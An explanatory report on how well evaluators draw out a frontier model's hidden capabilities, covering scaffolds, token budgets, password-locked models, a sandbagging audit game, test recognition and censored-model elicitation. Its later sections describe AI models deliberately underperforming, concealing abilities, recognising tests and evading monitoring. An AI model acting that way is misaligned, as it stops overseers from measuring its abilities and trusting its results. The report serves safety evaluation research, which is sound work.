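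Evaluations can also overstate danger by making the task easier than in real life. The Frontier Model Forum notes that studies of whether a model helps novices in the laboratory give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a malicious group would have to arrange for itself. METR's checks can't correct for this, because the model did help with the task as set, so evaluators have to account for the missing obstacles in the threat model.

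If the evaluator simply elicited the model better than the attacker would, the score is accurate for the model but overstates what that attacker could get from it. To address this, the evaluator can report results at several levels of effort. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly for this purpose. In the hospital example, the developer would report both the four networks that the customer version solved in one attempt and the seventeen that the helpful-only version solved in ten attempts.

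## How far scores rise when elicitation improves

The jump from four networks to seventeen in the hospital example is fictional, but evaluators can measure a real elicitation gap by giving one model the same test twice and changing only the elicitation. The measured gaps vary widely.

| Model | Task | First score | Later score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Exploiting buffer overflows in small programs, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 1.00 | Room to reason, tools and feedback (Project Naptime) |
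| GPT-4 Turbo | Crashing programs through other memory errors, 20 attempts | 0.32 | 0.55 | Same |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Buffer overflows, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.21 | Same |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Buffer overflows with Naptime's tools, 20 attempts | 0.26 | 0.72 | One more sentence in the prompt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% | 98.6% | Scaffold that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
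| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games from the same set | 13.3% | 38.3% | Same |
| GPT-6 Astra | Open mathematics problems (FrontierMath Erdős) | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 | More attempts, larger budgets, varied set-ups |
| A recent frontier model | Short hacking tasks | 40-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | 20 times as many tokens |
| GPT-5 Pro | Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 6 of 48 | 6 of 48 | Evaluator's scaffold instead of the web app |

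### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Language models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and asked for an input that would crash the program. The model had to reply with the answer alone, so it couldn't reason in writing first, and it couldn't run the program.

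Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, let a model work more like a human security researcher. The model could look up any function in the code, run Python scripts for exact calculations and use a debugger to see how the program handled a trial input. The software automatically checked whether an answer worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand's headline result is a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. This compares Meta's figure for GPT-4 Turbo with one attempt to a score that took more than one. The score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 when both setups had one attempt, and from 0.20 to 1.00 when both had 20. The one-attempt rise is 35-fold and the 20-attempt rise only fivefold, even though the latter is larger in points, so ratios mean little when the starting score is close to zero. More attempts with Meta's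 prompt would probably not have closed the gap, because every success with that prompt was a partial solution worth half marks.

The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory errors, needs more correction. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must belong to another model. Meta had also unintentionally left an easy way to crash some of the test programs. Glazunov and Brand removed it and reran the tests, using a more sensitive crash detector with both prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's score then rose from 0.32 to 0.55, still a large gain.

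Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's original prompt mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Without that sentence, Naptime barely raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows. Glazunov and Brand expected the sentence to help that model too but don't report a result for it. Smaller models also had trouble chaining several tool calls, so a scaffold with many tools helped them less.

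A gain on one test is hard to compare with a gain on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and a model trained with five times the computation would also have scored 50 without the scaffold. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then five.

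Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques for tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions and generating training data. Most had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five, and some of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which suggests that many people who could never train a frontier model could afford to improve one. But the review included no new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that worked. A gain of five on one benchmark also doesn't mean the model will perform on other tasks as if it had been trained with five times the compute.

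### Puzzle games and open mathematics problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how few moves the model needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model selects between moves. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record of the game gets long, replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction).

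The two headline scores also used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort, and from 54.8% to 99.9% two settings lower. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness. The better results also cost less, with the maximum-effort run costing about $17,300 instead of $26,100.

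OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the finding.

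People can easily mistake such a gap for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% with a different harness against Sol's 7.8% with the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, so the newer model was still far better, but by 55 points rather than 92.

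The mathematics case involved more money rather than a better memory. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures. Bloom chose them from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Under the official rules, it got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

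Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and the total rose from two to five. Astra had solved the original two on every attempt. It solved one of the additional three in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. Each solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, in a run that cost $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the official score because the run went over the budget limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software applied an older model's rates and let Astra spend almost twice the intended amount. The official score therefore depended on a choice of budget unrelated to what the model could do.

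The extra attempts also show how quickly returns can fall. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and the extra ones added three solutions. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. It varied the budget, the set-up and the number of attempts without a fixed plan, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

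Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had not solved 12 of those 17 in Epoch's attempts. A stronger model or a human may have solved them, so they don't measure Astra's elicitation gap.

Puzzle games and pure mathematics do not test dangerous abilities, but they are informative because the causes of failure also occur in dangerous-capability evaluations. A harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move would also hamper a network attack that takes hundreds of commands, and a spending limit can stop an exploit just before it works. The size of the gain does not carry over, so a 36-point rise on puzzle games gives no estimate of how much a hacking test score would rise.

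### Token budgets in hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured the effect of larger token budgets on cyber tasks. It reports results partly as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI usually capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, and it acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the cap because the latest models would otherwise succeed at nearly all of its short tasks, making the time horizon impossible to calculate.

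AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the recent progress trend about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the additional tokens.

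Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap affects them first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship between human time and tokens is approximate, and AISI has tested it only in cyber and software engineering.

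Ordinary criminals can afford these budgets. In an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An evaluator pays more because a reliable score requires many tasks and several runs of each.

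In that study, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes a little over four doublings. If each doubling added three points, the success rate would rise by about 13 points, and raising it another 13 would require a billion tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets, so a budget that was adequate for one generation may be too small for the next.

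AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated networks when its token budget reached 100 million.

### Where more effort added little

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks covering a range of subjects outside cybersecurity. They compared each benchmark's typical published inference compute budget with a larger one, and reported the disappointing results along with the impressive ones.

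| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
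| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest case of little gain from a larger token budget, since its budget grew more than six-hundredfold. The two software benchmarks started from budgets that were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on them by about 25%, so the measured gain depends largely on the starting budget. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely.

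Feedback also raised scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and credited the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Hackers benefit from this because they often learn at once whether an exploit worked. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell which was better would get worse answers than the ones credited.

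Changing the scaffold can also make no difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems, one through OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six problems each time and eight different problems across both runs, so the second attempt helped even though the new scaffold did not. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a similar result from OEIS Open, a set of conjectures about integer sequences, where giving the agent subagents, lasting memory and an offline library of mathematics papers did not change its accuracy. Fine-tuning for hacking also brought only small gains in the gpt-oss study.

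Scores tended to rise a lot when the first set-up lacked something the task needed, and little when it lacked nothing or when the task was too hard even with better elicitation. An evaluator who sees only the first score usually can't tell which case applies.

### Why famous examples exaggerate the usual gain

Naptime and ARC-AGI-3 are well known because the scores rose so much. If 100 teams improve their scaffolds, and 90 gain two points while ten gain forty, the average gain is 5.8 points. But if only the ten teams that gained forty publish, readers will think that a better scaffold usually adds forty points. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the same problem in AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

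Researchers also tend to look for elicitation problems where they already suspect them. Glazunov and Brand chose a test that they considered badly posed. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's low score puzzled it, and would have had less reason to look if the score had been as high as expected. Companies then choose which result to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", the higher of the two headline figures.

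A developer that has released a model because it scored low on a dangerous-capability evaluation has little reason to publish evidence that better elicitation would have raised the score. Public examples may therefore miss some gains on dangerous tasks, even though they may exaggerate gains on ordinary benchmarks. There is also no standard correction that would turn a measured score into an upper bound, because the gain from better elicitation depends on the model, the task and how good the first set-up was.

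### What novices got from the models

Specialists did the elicitation in all these cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people with little experience could get from the models. The trial ran for eight weeks in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of its 153 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and could have held participants back.

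The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

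Other results were a little more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction in success and a large increase.

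Models had done very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts, but this did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory. One reason Hong and colleagues suggest is that written tests leave out much of what laboratory work requires, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

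The other reason is that the novices may have elicited the models poorly. They had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Novices may also not know which follow-up questions to ask, or may miss wrong answers. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, which an expert might have caught. But participants who simply used the models more did no better in the cell task.

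The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no group of skilled users. A third group could have had experienced users write the prompts and novices do the laboratory work. If that group had done much better, poor elicitation would be the likely cause; otherwise, the obstacle would more likely be the physical work or the models themselves. The trial shows that a high score obtained by experts is a poor guide to what a novice will achieve, but it doesn't measure the elicitation gap between them.

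The low completion rates leave even the main result uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and novices may have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, or of what people could do with better scaffolds. Participants had to work alone and could not study the tasks outside their four-hour sessions, whereas a real group could share the work and keep trying for months.

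## Tests on models with known hidden abilities

Larger budgets and more attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's total from two Erdős conjectures to five, but nobody could say whether it was capable of a sixth. Comparing two set-ups shows how much more one drew out than the other, but not how much both missed. To measure that, researchers build a model whose hidden ability they already know. They train it to do a task well when the prompt contains a set phrase, the password, and badly otherwise. Then they try to draw out the ability without the password.

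Suppose such a password-locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50%. The fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%. With an ordinary model, an evaluator would see only the rise from 10% to 50% and could not tell whether any hidden ability remained.

### Unlocking with a few good answers

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting has missed, but they knew of few natural cases to study. One came from earlier work, which found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

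The researchers password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A locked model answered like a strong model trained for the task when given the password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model that attempted the problems but did worse.

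On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration (a good answer written out in full) often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one letter gives a model much less information than a whole program. This fits the earlier finding, measured with EDL, that eliciting a latent ability takes few bits of training.

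On code critiques, however, more demonstrations did not bring the model up to its score with the password. This was probably because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong version by rewarding good critiques, which worked better than training it to copy reference ones. When the model was trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and less able model, it outscored Llama but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

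Training on one subject often unlocked others. In one experiment, the researchers gave each subject its own password, and 512 demonstrations from a single subject still usually recovered about as much performance as 512 from all the subjects. Demonstrations from a subject they had not locked recovered much less.

### When nobody can supply a good answer

If a model can find flaws that no human expert would find, no human can write a demonstration of how to find them. An evaluator may still be able to recognise success, since a program can check whether an exploit works.

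Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code critiques. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave few correct answers to reward. When they locked a model to produce random tokens instead, training recovered nothing.

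Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes here too, so an evaluator can't conclude much if the training fails to raise a score of zero on a hacking task.

### A stronger lock

An elicitation method that recovers a weakly hidden ability may fail when the ability is better hidden. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore compared methods on ordinary password-locked models and on more robust ones made with a technique called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering recovered it in neither. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the more robust model.

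Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it. Their results suggest that success with prompts on one type of test is weak evidence about the other, and dangerous-capability evaluations use both.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to find security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. They locked one copy of the model with a password. The table shows how many of the harder flaws each copy found without the password.

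| Elicitation | Unlocked copy | Password-locked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 71.2% | 0.7% |
| One solved example in the prompt | 81.0% | 13.7% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by a weaker model | 76.5% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Two steps of fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers to the task | 23.5% | 61.4% |

Persistent questioning recovered about half of the hidden ability. The two training steps recovered 86% of it, measured against the unlocked copy's score with an ordinary prompt. The weaker model that supplied the answers found only 7.8% of these flaws itself, so the locked copy can't have learned most of the skill from it.

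The same two steps cut the unlocked copy's score by two-thirds. Fine-tuning on poor or irrelevant answers can remove a lock but also damage the ability behind it. After training on unrelated conversations, the two copies scored almost the same, which suggests that the lock had largely gone and that the remaining shortfall was damage from the training. An evaluator should therefore test a model before, during and after fine-tuning, and take the best result seriously. The test set held only 51 hard flaws, so small differences in the table mean little.

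Finke and colleagues also built a model to resist elicitation. It stayed at 7.8% after the same two steps, but its resistance failed soon afterwards as training continued.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden ability. Someone testing a new model doesn't know whether it has one, and may mistake a lack of ability for deliberate failure. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this uncertainty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

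The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hard science questions, beginners' hacking challenges, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect player. The red team had password-locked two of the models, Cedar and Oak, both based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. A model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test with its password.

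The other three were honest, though the red team could give them odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes changed language while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each honest one, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations per test.

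| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have got three right. After the first phase, the team even reported that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The team's reported probabilities were probably more extreme than its real beliefs because of the rules for winning.

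Much of the trouble came from treating ordinary mistakes as suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. For comparison, the blue team also had a small Llama model that it knew was honest. Yew was the same model with the useless layers added, yet the team found its behaviour suspicious, partly because they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better.

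The blue team also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual gains in performance, but some prompts helped honest models at least as much as they helped Cedar. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception, did better and gave consistently high readings on Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

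### What one correct demonstration did

Fine-tuning gave different results. For each model and test it had time for, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and trained the model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and rose most where it had been sandbagging most. They always ended above what it scored with its password.

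The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one demonstration, which raised its score by about 35 points. They concluded that training on a single correct demonstration had fully elicited the abilities of both sandbagging models.

"Fully" here means at least up to the score with the password, which Oak exceeded. The password added only 13 points to Oak's score, so most of its 35-point rise came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak to use the tools better, or improved a skill that even the unlocked model used poorly. The method also exaggerates gains slightly, because the blue team measured performance at several stages of training and kept the best result on the evaluation itself, which made lucky scores more likely to be chosen.

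The demonstration had to come from a task on which the model was sandbagging. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training Oak on a reasoning puzzle raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking, because Oak had not been sandbagging on the puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that training on subjects outside the lock had little effect. The blue team saw no transfer from the puzzles to hacking, became less suspicious of Oak, and reached the wrong answer about it.

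Training the models not to refuse requests didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no sandbagging model's performance improved and most scores got worse, so a helpful-only model may still be sandbagging. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the tests.

### Recovering an ability and detecting intent

The same training that exposed Cedar also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the small Llama model on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always responded in the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

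A rise in score after training therefore doesn't show that a model was underperforming on purpose. The model may have misunderstood the format, or had a weakness that one good example corrected. Requiring a minimum rise doesn't solve the problem, because the game's rules counted a hidden gap of ten points as sandbagging, and honest models gained ten points too. A higher minimum would avoid flagging those honest models but could also miss a model with a small hidden gap.

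Detection is even harder when few models sandbag. Suppose 5 of 100 models do, and training raises the scores of all 5, along with a fifth of the 95 honest models. Of the 24 models that improved, 19 were honest, so treating a higher score as proof of sandbagging would be wrong about four times in five. These numbers are invented, but deliberate sandbagging is likely to be much rarer than ordinary under-elicitation.

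To decide on safeguards, a developer usually only needs to recover the ability. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a hacking test from 30% to 70% and the capability threshold is 60%, the model needs the stronger safeguards whatever caused the initial low score. This is part of the reason Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the evaluation task, which deals with both deliberate and accidental underperformance.

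Whether a model held back deliberately matters for other decisions. Finke and colleagues consider a model that scans a company's code for flaws and reports only those that human reviewers would probably find anyway. The company can't fine-tune the model on all the code it will check. A developer who knew that a model had deliberately held back in one test would have reason to distrust the model's work elsewhere, even after training had restored the test score.

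A hidden ability doesn't prove intent either. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer might create one by accident, for instance by only suppressing dangerous knowledge when trying to remove it. Cedar may not have been aware that it was holding anything back, because the red team had trained it directly to imitate a weaker model.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model would usually have to recognise that it was being tested to sandbag selectively. Frontier models can often recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

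The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest always did best. Measuring this ability also required elicitation, because a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. The argument assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. It also doesn't show whether a model that recognises a test will behave differently.

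Some models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested. That decision concerned the model's propensities, which are easier to fake than abilities, since a model that suspects a test can choose to behave well but can't solve a problem that is beyond it.

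A model's remarks about being tested may matter less than they seem to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were abilities that varied independently. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence isn't reassuring.

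There is evidence that models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, in the right circumstances. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which frontier models hid their abilities in scenarios the researchers constructed. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform without detection, but testers were pushing it to evade monitoring. These results don't show how often models sandbag in ordinary dangerous-capability evaluations, where nobody asks them to or sets up a reason for it.

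Recognizing a benchmark can also inflate a model's score, because the model may use that knowledge to cheat.

### From artificial cases to natural ones

The results of the password experiments apply to an ordinary model only to the extent that its hidden abilities resemble the artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out several differences. A password is a simple rule, while a natural ability might depend on context in a much more complicated way. They also trained the strong version on the task before locking it, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to elicit. And the weak answers included some correct ones that reinforcement learning could build on, but a real model might not produce any.

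They tested one of these worries, that an ability might be unusually easy to uncover if fine-tuning had hidden it only after the model had learned it. They trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, with the password present from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small. This is some reassurance about the timing of the lock, but the models had only 18 million parameters, so it is very little reassurance about larger models.

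The tasks also made elicitation easier. A program or a reference solution could check nearly all the answers, and a stronger model or an answer key could supply demonstrations. Evaluators may have no such checks or demonstrations for a long research project or a dangerous laboratory procedure. Researchers also knew the model's score with the password, so if fine-tuning recovered only 20% of the hidden ability, they would know to try different settings.

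Password-locked models also leave out abilities that no prompt can reveal. Researchers can only show that a model has a hidden ability by unlocking it with the password, so every hidden ability in these studies has a prompt that reveals it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how hard it would be to find an ability that only fine-tuning reveals.

Defenders of the method can reply that the cases are more varied than this suggests. Researchers have locked abilities behind passwords and subtler triggers, locked one task or many, and added the locks before or after the main training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added three families of models trained to keep secrets, and found methods that helped auditors uncover those secrets. If fine-tuning recovers abilities across such different cases, how the abilities were hidden may not matter much.

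A plausible explanation is that a locked model still has the ability but has learned when not to use it. Training it on correct answers then only has to change when it uses the ability. Finke and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training on unrelated conversations raised their locked copy's score from 0.7% to 31.4% without teaching it anything about security flaws.

This makes the inference from artificial cases more reasonable, but the cases are less independent than they seem, because most use some version of the password design and in most of them researchers directly trained the model to underperform. Oak also shows that the explanation holds only if training reaches the situation in which the model underperforms. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own goals might respond strategically to training, which password-locked models are not built to do. But such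 a model might have to reason about when to underperform, and an evaluator could catch it by reading that reasoning.

Censored models let researchers test elicitation methods on knowledge they didn't have to hide themselves. Some Chinese developers train their open-weight models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such topics and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

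They compared many of the same elicitation methods. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. This brought out more facts in both of the Qwen3 models they studied, but also more false claims in the smaller one. Putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, and it worked on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The largest gain came from fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3 model to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%.

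The training examples contained none of the sensitive facts, so the model must already have known them. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge that a developer suppressed for its own reasons. However, the developer suppressed the facts on purpose, so the case isn't fully natural. Recalling a fact is also simpler than carrying out an attack. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made the knowledge easier to elicit.

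No method removed every false answer. The 27% of facts that the fine-tuned model still missed may include some it never learned, some that didn't come up in ten answers, and some it knew but the training failed to bring out. The researchers could have checked how many belonged to the last group if they had had a password.

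## Whether elicitation can set an upper bound

An ordinary model has no password, so its evaluators can't see how much their elicitation missed. A developer that wants to claim an upper bound, meaning a level that the model's performance will not exceed under stated conditions, has to argue for it. The argument needs five premises:

1. The evaluators' skill, access and effort at least equal those of the actors of concern.
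2. The proxy task is no harder than the real one, so a model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one too.
3. The remaining failures are real, in the sense that no easy repair would turn them into successes.
4. The evaluators' training would have removed any underperformance, deliberate or not.
5. Conditions stay the same after the test, or a safety margin covers the change.

If all five are true, the actors of concern should not be able to get anything dangerous from the model that the evaluators could not.

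*Safety case template for frontier AI* works through an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. It lists "defeaters", the known ways a claim could fail. Under the template, evaluators test the easiest dangerous uses first, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

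### Evidence for the premises

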